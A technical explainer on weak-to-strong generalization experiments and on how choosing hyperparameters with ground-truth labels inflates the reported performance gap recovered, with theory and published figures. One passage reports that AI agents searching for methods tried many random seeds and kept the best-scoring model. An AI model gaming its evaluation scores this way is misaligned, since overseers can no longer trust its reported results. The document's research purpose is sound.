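# How much weak-to-strong gains shrink when hyperparameters are tuned without ground-truth labels

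## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored and where true labels enter

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model, trained on the error-prone answers of a weaker model, to end up more accurate than that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, named the phenomenon and introduced its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were motivated by a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers correct today's models largely by having people rate their behaviour, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. A future model might write a million lines of code that no reviewer could follow, and its human supervisors would then be the weaker party. The team studied an analogous setup in which a small model stands in for the human and a large one for the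 superhuman system.

Experimenters have the true labels, which future supervisors would lack. They need these labels to score the experiment, but they can also use them, on purpose or without much thought, to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as training length that the experimenter picks and the model does not learn. Part of a reported gain may therefore disappear on a task where nobody has the true labels.

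### The experiment, step by step

For a given task, with a dataset and a measure of performance (usually accuracy), the procedure runs as follows.

1. The experimenters split the training data in half and train a small pretrained model on the first half, using true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicts the answers for the second half, which it has never seen. Its predictions are the weak labels. They are often "soft", meaning probabilities such as 0.7 for yes.
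3. The experimenters train a larger pretrained model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. They train a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.
5. They test all three models on further examples, again with true labels.

Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments on 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions and balanced so that guessing scores 50%. They put examples that shared a question or passage in the same half of the data, to keep near-copies of the supervisor's training examples out of the other half. They also used chess puzzles (50,000 to train the supervisor, 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 to test) and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

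Step 4 involves a small choice about which half of the data to train the ceiling on. The older script in OpenAI's public code release, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), trains the ceiling on the same half as the student, so the two differ only in their labels. The newer script saves computation by training one set of models on the first half and using them as both supervisors and ceilings.

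Many experiments also need data to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models (Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B), lists four splits. Two have true labels, one for training the supervisor and one for the final test. The other two have weak labels, one for training the student and one for deciding when to stop, so no true labels are used to choose the stopping point.

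### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from true labels. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR, and one that beats the ceiling scores above 1. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports a method whose students beat the ceiling by 0.11 accuracy points on average when training and test data came from the same source. The ceiling is one model trained in one way, and it can be too low. If the supervisor scores 70% and the student 82%, the PGR is 0.60 against a ceiling of 90%, but 0.75 against a carelessly trained ceiling of 86%.

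The effect of tuning on PGR depends heavily on the denominator, which is the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy. If worse settings lower the student's accuracy by 2 points, PGR falls by 0.10 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.40 when it is 5. Published gaps cover much of this range. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports supervisor and ceiling accuracies for three language tasks, with Qwen-1.8B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the strong one. Burns and colleagues report them for an image-recognition experiment in which one supervisor, AlexNet, taught two students.

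| Task and student | Source | Supervisor (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gap (points) | PGR lost per 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Qwen-14B | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 83.80 | 93.40 | 9.60 | 0.21 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-14B | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 78.92 | 89.91 | 10.99 | 0.18 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-14B | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 79.13 | 89.72 | 10.59 | 0.19 |
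| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 63.7 | 7.1 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/8 | Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 74.9 | 18.3 | 0.11 |

The two ImageNet rows also show that PGR can rank students in the opposite order from accuracy. The ViT student was more accurate than the ResNet student (64.2% versus 60.7%) but had a lower PGR (0.415 versus 0.578), because the ViT's ceiling was further above the weak supervisor's accuracy.

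Chance variation grows by the same factor. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The ratio of these uncertainties implies an accuracy gap of about 21 points, which is fairly wide. With a gap of 5 points, the same uncertainty in accuracy would produce an uncertainty of ± 0.18 in PGR, which is larger than many of the differences researchers report between methods.

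PGR becomes meaningless as the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling nears zero. EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. OpenAI's plotting code skips any pair in which the weak model beats the strong one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which uses a more recent version of the experiment, lists a substantial gap among its reasons for choosing a particular pair of models. Comparing PGR across papers can also mislead, because EleutherAI computes it from ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, while most others use accuracy, and the same models can have a different PGR on each measure.

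### Choices that true labels can steer

Between step 3 and step 5 an experimenter makes a string of decisions, and any of them can draw on the answer key.

- The checkpoint. Training produces a series of intermediate versions of the student, and one can keep whichever scores best on true labels. Burns and colleagues did this as a diagnostic and found that it raised PGR, but they wrote that it "cheats" and does not count as a valid method. They add that best-checkpoint accuracies may be slightly too high, since evaluation is noisy and a maximum picks out lucky readings.
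- The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A comment in OpenAI's code describes its default rates as "not particularly tuned". EleutherAI used a single rate for the student on every dataset.
- The number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Burns and colleagues used two for language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modelling. When the student is much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rises early and then falls as it picks up the supervisor's errors, so choosing the length of training is close to choosing a checkpoint.
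- Loss weights, which set the balance when a method adds further terms to the training objective.
- The random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic experiment, had AI agents search for better methods and let them request scores as often as they liked. In an extreme case an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
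- The method itself. Burns and colleagues say that they checked performance against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks.

True labels can influence an experimenter's choices through scores, even if the experimenter never sees the labels. Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environment and gave the agents only PGR scores as feedback. That was enough for the researchers to describe their own test set as, in effect, "a validation set", meaning data used to make choices.

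The public code also makes this mistake easy. It has no validation split or early stopping, and by default it scores the student only at the end of training. A user who asks for more frequent evaluation gets a running record of test accuracy and can report the best number in it.

### Why the ceiling and the final test are different

True labels also enter the experiment in other places, where they do no harm. A use of true labels is harmless if the student would have come out the same had the experimenters not seen those labels until training was over and every choice was made. Checkpoint selection fails this test, but the ceiling passes because it doesn't affect the student and only sets the top of the scale. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study that rewrites PGR in terms of excess risk (error above the lowest achievable level), also treats the ceiling only as a reference.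 Researchers can therefore tune the ceiling on true labels as much as they like, using separate validation data, and probably should, since a weak ceiling makes every student look better.

The final test passes the same check, provided that it comes after all the choices. Training the supervisor is a slightly unusual case, because it requires true labels. But that step only produces a teacher of limited competence, whereas a human supervisor's competence would come from elsewhere, and the student never sees those labels, only the supervisor's predictions. Burns and colleagues defend their use of true labels in a similar way, as being "for scientific and evaluation purposes", while noting that such labels will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

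The final test would also be missing in the situation the experiment imitates, so someone who tuned badly on weak labels would have no score that revealed the mistake. EleutherAI ends its account by pointing out that even if a model generalizes in the right direction, somebody has to verify this, which takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

### Three tuning rules and the gap between them

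Oracle tuning means choosing hyperparameters, or a stopping point, by performance on true labels from the target task. Weak-label tuning means choosing them by agreement with, or loss on, held-out weak labels. Burns and colleagues used weak-label tuning to decide when to stop training on the language tasks, and EleutherAI used it to decide when to stop training its students. Fixed defaults are settings decided in advance, as in the chess and reward-modelling runs, which ran for a set number of epochs.

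Researchers rarely choose all of a paper's hyperparameters by the same rule. They may use weak labels to decide when to stop training but true labels to pick the learning rate, so each hyperparameter has to be checked separately. Whether a setting counts as a fixed default also depends on how it was first chosen. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, then used the same settings for the rest. The settings are fixed defaults on the other 14 datasets, because no true labels from those tasks went into them. This doesn't hold for the 8 tuning datasets, even with GPT-4, because the team had already fitted the settings to those tasks with smaller models. A developer could likewise tune on tasks that people can check, but could only hope that the settings also work well on tasks that people can't.

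The tuning gap is the PGR under oracle tuning minus the PGR under one of the other two rules, for the same method and task. With the same supervisor and ceiling on both sides, it reduces to

$$\text{tuning gap} = \frac{\text{student}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{student}_{\text{other rule}}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

For example, a supervisor might score 70% and the ceiling 90%. If the student scores 84% with oracle tuning and 82% with weak-label tuning, the PGRs are 0.70 and 0.60, and the tuning gap is 0.10.

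The size of the tuning gap depends on which examples the oracle uses to select a setting. If it selects the candidate that scores best on the same test examples used for the reported score, no other rule choosing among those candidates can beat it, and the gap will tend to be positive even when all the settings are equally good. A cleaner design has the oracle select on a separate validation set with true labels. The gap then measures the benefit of tuning with true labels, with much less influence from chance, and it can be negative.

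### The auxiliary confidence loss

One method needs writing out in full, because it brings several new hyperparameters with it and because Burns and colleagues obtained their best language results with it. Plain training penalizes the student for departing from the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even where the supervisor disagrees:

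$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the target; f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on example x; and f_w(x) is the weak label. The last symbol is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this hardened prediction counts.

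The same loss can be written as a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the student's hardened prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5, so the hardened prediction is 1. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.65, and with α at 0.75 it is 0.825, which pushes the student slightly further from the supervisor. Once α reaches 0.5, even a fully confident weak label can't move the target across 0.5 from the student's hardened prediction. The student needs to have learned the task from the supervisor before then, which is presumably why α starts at zero and rises. This also suggests that the maximum of α and the speed of its rise can affect the results.

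Even among close relatives of the original experiment, the settings differ:

| Setting | Burns and colleagues | OpenAI's public code | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum α | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm-up of α | linear, over the first 20% of training | first 10% of training | not stated |
| Threshold t | half of each batch counts as "yes" | share of "yes" follows the weak labels in the batch | median of the last 32 predictions |

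The public code has an odd warm-up that the table doesn't fully show. As written, α rises gradually to only 0.05 over the first tenth of training, then jumps to 0.5. OpenAI warns that the release does not use the paper's exact settings, but says that results are qualitatively similar with large gaps in model size and several seeds.

The threshold rule uses a little information about the true labels. It sets t so that exactly half of a batch counts as "yes", which relies on knowing that half of the true answers are "yes". The experimenters know this because they balanced the datasets. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the rule incorporates a prior over the labels. They found its effect small or neutral for most models and datasets and significant in a few, and they advise computing the share of "yes" labels from the weak supervisor's predictions when the classes are unbalanced.

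## What theory predicts about the loss from tuning on weak labels

When an experimenter tries several settings and keeps the one with the best true-label score, the gain usually comes partly from a setting that may really be better and partly from chance, which probably raised its score. A developer without true labels loses only the benefit of the better setting, since the gain from chance would disappear on a fresh test set anyway. Basic statistics can roughly estimate the gain from chance. The loss from missing the better setting is harder to predict and depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the weak supervisor makes.

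### Real gain and optimism

Suppose that oracle tuning on the test set picks setting o, and that weak-label tuning or a fixed default picks setting w. Let A be a student's true accuracy, which only an unlimited test set would reveal, and S its score on the actual test set. On average,

$$\text{tuning gap} = \frac{\overbrace{(A_o - A_w)}^{\text{real gain}} + \overbrace{(S_o - A_o)}^{\text{optimism}}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

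The score of w is also noisy, but w was not chosen for its score on this test set, so the error in that score is zero on average.

If all the settings are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score overstates its setting's true accuracy on average by about 1.03 standard deviations of a single score with four settings, 1.16 with five and 1.27 with six. With 1,000 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of five scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. That adds 0.07 to the PGR when the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, and 0.29 when they are 5 points apart.

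Subtracting the full amount from a published result would usually overcorrect. Experimenters normally score all their students on the same test examples, so an unusually easy test set raises every score without favoring any one setting. If the errors have correlation ρ, the optimism shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ), which is one half at ρ = 0.75. It also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest. However, the number of settings has to include everything the experimenters tried, and papers often leave some of that out.

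A lucky random seed can produce a student that really is more accurate, even on new test data. But the advantage won't persist if the student is retrained with another seed, so it is little evidence that the hyperparameters are better.

### When agreement favours the worse student

In a task with yes-or-no answers, let a be the supervisor's accuracy. Let c be the student's accuracy on examples where the supervisor is correct, and e its accuracy on examples where the supervisor is wrong. Where the supervisor is correct, the student agrees with it by being correct as well. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student can agree only by being wrong too, since there are just two answers. So

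$$\text{accuracy} = ac + (1-a)e, \qquad \text{agreement} = ac + (1-a)(1-e)$$

When the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy rises and its agreement with the supervisor falls by the same amount. A hypothetical example has a supervisor with an accuracy of 0.70, a ceiling of 0.90 and two candidate settings.

| Setting | c | e | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
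| X | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.575 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.776 | 0.896 | 0.38 |

An experimenter who would pick X with true labels picks Y when tuning on weak labels, because Y scores comfortably higher on them, and PGR falls from 0.575 to 0.38. The example has no test noise, so the whole tuning gap of 0.195 is a real loss, and a larger validation set of weak labels wouldn't reduce it.

In general, accuracy and agreement rank two settings in opposite orders whenever

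$$(1-a)\,|e_X - e_Y| > a\,|c_X - c_Y|$$

Here the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.021. With a supervisor accuracy of 0.70, the order flips only if the settings differ at least about 2.3 times as much in e as in c. At 0.90 they have to differ at least nine times as much, so misranking should be more common when the supervisor is less accurate.

Weak labels can still identify settings that ruin training. If a learning rate is so high that c drops from 0.95 to 0.60, agreement falls by about 25 points, more than most changes in e could offset. Weak labels are less reliable for fine choices among settings that all work, where the student gets closer to the supervisor on both correct and incorrect answers. In the extreme case, a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has an agreement of 1, the maximum, and a PGR of 0.

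### Random mistakes and learnable mistakes

Weak-label tuning works much better if the supervisor's mistakes are random. The student is then equally accurate where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong, so c and e both equal the student's overall accuracy A, and agreement becomes (1−a) + (2a−1)A, which rises with A for any supervisor better than chance. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the same linear relationship for any number of classes, provided every wrong label is equally likely. Under that condition, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on noisy labels also has the best accuracy on true labels.

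Even then, differences between students are harder to detect with weak labels. With a supervisor at 0.70, a student that is 2 points more accurate agrees with the weak labels only 0.8 points more often, so an experimenter needs roughly six times as many validation examples as with ground-truth labels to detect the difference as reliably. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) calculate that with 1,000 noisy validation examples, there is at most a 1% chance that a single classifier's score is more than 4.8 points too high. That would be good enough to reject a broken model, but not to choose between settings that differ by only a point or two, as many do.

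Chen and colleagues also allow some mistakes to be more common than others, as long as the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and the correct label remains the most likely one. They prove that a perfect classifier, if the model can represent one, gets the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, and that a classifier close to that maximum must be close to perfect. This doesn't guarantee that noisy labels rank imperfect students correctly. Suppose half the examples are truly "yes" and half are truly "no", and the supervisor labels every "no" correctly but mislabels 40% of the "yes" examples. A one-point gain in accuracy on the "no" examples then raises agreement with the supervisor five times as much as the same gain on the "yes" examples, though both add equally to true accuracy. Choosing the student with the highest agreement can therefore favor one that is slightly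 better on "no" examples over one that is more accurate overall.

A weak supervisor in these experiments is a trained model whose mistakes depend on the input, so it fits neither description. For example, it might misread every sentence with a double negative. Toner and Storkey require the most likely noisy label to be correct for every input, which they note could fail if people label most pictures of wolves as dogs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question breaks this condition on every example it gets wrong. Toner and Storkey say their theory supports the method only for uniform random noise, though they report good results with other kinds.

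Agreement with the weak labels remains a usable guide if the student can't learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, because they are then effectively random to the student. But a student that has learned to predict them will also reproduce them on held-out examples, where the supervisor makes the same mistakes. Holding out some weak labels therefore protects against memorizing individual examples but not against learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

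### Disagreement as a measure of gain

If agreement can mislead, one might look for students that disagree with their supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem that seems to support this. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit, and they show that

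$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student's error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is how much the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, and all those the student can make as a region. The weak labels are a point outside the region, and training moves the student to the point inside it that is closest to them. The theorem assumes that the truth lies inside the region and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The lines from the student to the weak labels and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two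 squared distances. Charikar and colleagues have in mind a pretrained model in which only the last linear layer is trained, which makes the region convex. They also prove a version with extra error terms for limited data and for a truth slightly outside the region.

For tuning, the theorem's most restrictive assumption is that training reaches the closest fit to the weak labels that the student can represent. Misfit in the theorem is the part of those labels that the student can't fit however long it trains. A student that has barely started training also disagrees with its supervisor, but that disagreement doesn't indicate a gain. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive the exact error for a wider group of linear students and find an additional term. The term vanishes for all targets and all supervisor mistakes only when the student is an exact projection, meaning the closest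 point in a linear space. Stopping early or penalizing large weights generally breaks this condition, so the simple link between misfit and gain fails for two of the hyperparameters that an experimenter would most like to use it to choose.

Charikar and colleagues derived a rule from their theorem for choosing among students that were each trained on a different weak supervisor. The rule selects the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. They tested it on three datasets of molecular properties, each with eight supervisors of different sizes.

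| Dataset | Supervisor error minus misfit, chosen student | True error, chosen student | Lowest true error of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule selected the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it selected the fourth best, whose error was 30% above the lowest. Two of the supposed upper limits are negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra error terms are not negligible.

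The rule also requires true labels to compute the supervisor's error. When an experimenter is choosing between settings with only one supervisor, that error is the same for every candidate, so the rule selects the student that disagrees most with the supervisor. This is the opposite of weak-label tuning, and it would select an untrained student if one were among the candidates.

For yes-or-no tasks, which the theorem doesn't cover, the definitions of c and e give a different relationship:

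$$\text{student accuracy} - a = \text{disagreement} - 2a(1-c)$$

The last term is twice the share of examples on which the student rejects a correct label. The student's gain therefore can't exceed its disagreement with the supervisor, whereas in the theorem the gain was at least as large as the disagreement. In setting X above, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 18.5% of examples. It corrects the supervisor on 15% and makes new mistakes on 3.5%, so it gains 11.5 points.

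Methods that improve the student by reducing its agreement with its supervisor should lose the most from tuning on weak labels. Charikar and colleagues note that adding auxiliary losses had both effects in the original OpenAI experiments. The auxiliary confidence loss is designed to reduce agreement, so an experimenter who chose its weight α by agreement with held-out weak labels would tend to pick a value near zero, which turns the method off. Plain training has no such weight and should lose less, though choosing its length on weak labels could still reduce performance.

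### Why no rule without true labels can always work

A more sophisticated rule might combine agreement, confidence and whatever else can be measured without true labels. Li and Cai show that there is a limit to this. For two students with predictions s and t and a true target f, the difference in squared error is

$$\text{error}(s) - \text{error}(t) = \overline{s^2} - \overline{t^2} - 2\,\overline{f\,(s-t)}$$

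where the bars are averages over all inputs. An experimenter can compute the first two terms from the students' predictions, but the last one contains the truth. Li and Cai use the formula to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The algebra is the same for two students trained with different learning rates.

They also construct two imaginary worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors and students, and differ only in the true labels. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 unit higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 units lower in the other. The best mixture of the two supervisors is 5/8 to 3/8 in one world and 3/8 to 5/8 in the other. Without true labels, any method for telling whether a student has improved on its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

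This is a worst case, and knowing more about how the supervisors learned can help. A few true labels can also help a great deal, because the comparison between two students depends on only one unknown number. In a yes-or-no task, only the examples on which the two students give different answers affect which one is more accurate. An experimenter could ask experts to check a sample of those, if experts can check any of them.

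### How long to train

Theorists have studied training length more than any other hyperparameter. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer learns. The student is the same kind of network as the supervisor, but wider. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same setup with an infinitely wide student and describes the student's error at every point in training.

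The student in this model learns different patterns in the supervisor's predictions at different speeds. After training time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of a pattern with speed ψ. At t = 5, that is 99% of a pattern with speed 1 and 5% of a pattern with speed 0.01. The student learns broad patterns quickly and intricate ones slowly. Because the supervisor is narrow, it gets the broad patterns mostly right, and its mistakes are largely in the intricate ones. A student that stops training at a good moment has therefore learned the task but few of the supervisor's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student's predictions converge to the supervisor's.

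Weak labels can't be used to find that moment. The student's distance from the weak labels shrinks throughout training, and because the model assumes unlimited data, it shrinks just as steadily on held-out weak labels, so tuning on them would never stop the run. A rule that stops training once progress is slow enough would stop it at a point unrelated to true accuracy. The tuning gap can therefore be as large as the entire gain. If the supervisor's error is 0.04, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere scores 1, the student's error can't go below 0.04², or 0.0016. A perfectly timed stop could then give a PGR of up to 0.96, measured on errors, while training to the end gives 0.

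Fixed defaults do better in this model. Oliveira and Paquette find a range of good stopping times, from when the student has learned the target until it starts to learn the patterns that contain most of the supervisor's errors. Their proofs for this type of network rely on an approximation that closely matched their simulations. The range depends on the complexity of the target, so a training length that suits one task may be too short or too long for another. Some targets have no ideal stopping time. In one example, by the time the student learns a small, intricate part of the target, it has already begun copying mistakes about the large, simple part. And if the supervisor can't represent part of the target, stopping at the best time may improve on the supervisor's error by at most a constant factor, so there is less gain to lose through bad tuning.

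Unlimited data is a strong assumption, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that the result depends on the amount of data. In their model, examples contain easy features, hard features or both, along with random noise. The weak supervisor can use only the easy features, so it guesses on examples that have only hard ones. It correctly labels examples that have both, and the student can learn the hard features from these.

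When weak labels are scarce, the student fits them largely by memorizing noise. Whether it outperforms its supervisor depends on the number of labels, and above a threshold it does so even after fitting every label, including the wrong ones. The number of training epochs matters much more when weak labels are plentiful. Oh and colleagues prove that the student goes through an early phase in which it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. In their experiments, accuracy then declined with further training, though they did not prove that it would. They suggest that once the student has fitted the correct labels, the remaining wrong ones dominate the updates and the student starts to forget the hard features.

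In their simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 weak labels, the fully trained student did about as well as its supervisor, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. A second experiment used modified images of handwritten digits and trained for 300 epochs regardless of dataset size. The student was 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and only 0.7 points above it with 2,500. Results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if a fixed number of epochs becomes too many as the dataset grows.

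Tuning on held-out weak labels might well not detect this kind of decline. If the supervisor is guessing on the examples with only hard features, a student that relies on real features will agree with it on about half of them, whether the student classifies them perfectly or can no longer classify them at all. Overall agreement would stay near 85% while true accuracy fell. If the student also learned whatever noise the supervisor's guesses depend on, agreement would rise.

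Forgetting can also affect tasks other than the one in training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) justifies early stopping on the grounds that it preserves what the student already knew about those tasks. PGR on the target task doesn't measure this forgetting, so even oracle tuning could fail to prevent it.

Stopping early also brings no benefit in some cases. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on cats and dogs, plus pictures of cars with random labels, which made up 20% of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse as they memorized the cars. Larger and deeper ones reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted all the random labels. In a simpler model that they solve exactly, the outcome depends on how the model measures similarity between inputs and on the share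 of random labels. For one similarity measure, training to the end is best when at most 26% of the labels are random. Above that level, stopping early mostly adds a few tenths of a percentage point in the results they plot. The label mistakes in this study are random, and weak-label tuning also works best with random mistakes. A large tuning gap for training length is therefore most likely when weak labels are plentiful and the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes.

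## Direct comparisons of tuning on true labels and on weak labels

In OpenAI's original experiments, Burns and colleagues measured the tuning gap directly, but only for the stopping point. They compared the last checkpoint of each training run with the one that agreed best with held-out weak labels and the one most accurate on true labels. All three share the same learning rate, training data and random seed, so any difference in PGR comes from the choice of checkpoint.

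### Three ways to stop the same run

The models were pretrained base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team trained students on the 22 language tasks for up to two epochs, in batches of 32 examples, and took the median PGR over all tasks and supervisor-student pairs under each stopping rule. For reward modelling, they trained for one epoch and compared only the best checkpoint with the last. The table gives the advantage of stopping on true labels, in points of 0.01 PGR.

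| Task and pairs | Training method | Advantage over the last checkpoint | Advantage over weak-label stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, all pairs | plain | about 15 | about 10 |
| Language, large capability gaps | plain | not reported | about 15 |
| Language, large capability gaps | confidence loss | not reported | about 5 |
| Reward modelling, all pairs | plain | about 5 | not reported |

The top row implies that stopping based on weak labels beat training to the end by about 5 points of PGR, only about a third of what a perfectly timed stop would have added. These differences are small in accuracy. With a 20-point accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling, 10 points of PGR is only 2 points of accuracy.

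These are differences between medians, which can hide changes in individual runs. If three runs end with PGRs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and stopping training at a better point raises the lowest to 0.4, the median stays at 0.5. However, the median isn't skewed by the extreme PGRs that arise when a supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. OpenAI also replaced dataset names with numbers in its plots, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of task lose most.

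OpenAI's main language results already used weak-label stopping, so these 10 points don't need to be subtracted from them. But in reward modelling, plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, so a true-label stop that adds 5 points would account for roughly a third of the resulting score. The team also tried generative finetuning, in which the student first learns to predict the text of the chatbot replies without seeing which ones people preferred. This added 10 to 20 points and, combined with true-label stopping, brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, which Burns and colleagues describe as competitive with the language and chess results. Their figures suggest something more like 20% to 30% without the true-label stop, so the higher range overstates what a developer who lacks true labels could achieve.

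### How much of the advantage is noise

As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, part of the true-label rule's advantage is luck, because it chose checkpoints by the same test scores it reported. They don't give the number of checkpoints or the size of each test set, but a rough calculation shows the effect could matter. Suppose a run has ten equally good checkpoints, 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.75 between the checkpoints' errors. The best score will then be about 1 point too high on average. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, that adds 5 points of PGR, half of the reported advantage over weak-label stopping.

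The results for the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, help estimate how much of the advantage is luck. The true-label rule had the same opportunity to pick lucky checkpoints with this loss, but its whole advantage at large capability gaps was about 5 points. Luck therefore can't account for much more than 5 points, unless true labels somehow led to worse checkpoints than weak labels did. Luck should matter no more in plain training, where checkpoints differ more in real quality and the best one needs less luck to be picked. So at large gaps, probably at least 10 of the 15 points in plain training are real.

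The 10-point figure for all pairs is less reliable because it includes pairs in which the supervisor and student are close in ability. For those pairs, the same error in measured accuracy produces a larger error in PGR. A replication with separate true-label validation data would show how much of the 10 points remains.

### When accuracy peaks

How much early stopping helps depends on how the student's ground-truth accuracy changes during training. When the supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training, and the last checkpoint was about as good as any. When the size gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to drop well before the end of the first epoch.

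A decline that early is unusual. Models normally overfit by memorizing examples they have seen several times, but during the first epoch every example is new. The student is instead learning how the supervisor tends to answer, including its mistakes, and applying that to new examples. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, students with plentiful weak labels also did best early in training.

Held-out weak labels don't reliably show when true accuracy peaks, because they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the weak training labels. Settings X and Y in the earlier example could also be an early and a late checkpoint from one run, where agreement with the weak labels rises while true accuracy falls.

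Agreement in the OpenAI experiments fits this account. Students that had plain training agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can happen only if they copied some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of settings it pushed agreement below the student's own accuracy. With yes-or-no answers,

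$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-a)(2e-1)$$

where a is the supervisor's accuracy and e is the student's accuracy on the examples the supervisor gets wrong. Agreement is therefore lower than accuracy exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even without early stopping, although accuracy fell during training when the capability gap was large. This is probably because a large student is capable enough to correct many of the supervisor's mistakes early in training. It can lose some of those corrections later and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small student that never made them. If so, larger students have a greater need for stopping at the right time.

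The stopping rule also affects comparisons between methods. When the gap between the weak and strong models is large, switching from weak-label to true-label stopping adds about 15 points to plain training and about 5 to the confidence loss, so the confidence loss's lead shrinks by about 10 points. This is modest compared with its lead of over 50 points for the most unequal pair of models, but it suggests that the confidence loss helps partly by limiting the harm from stopping too late.

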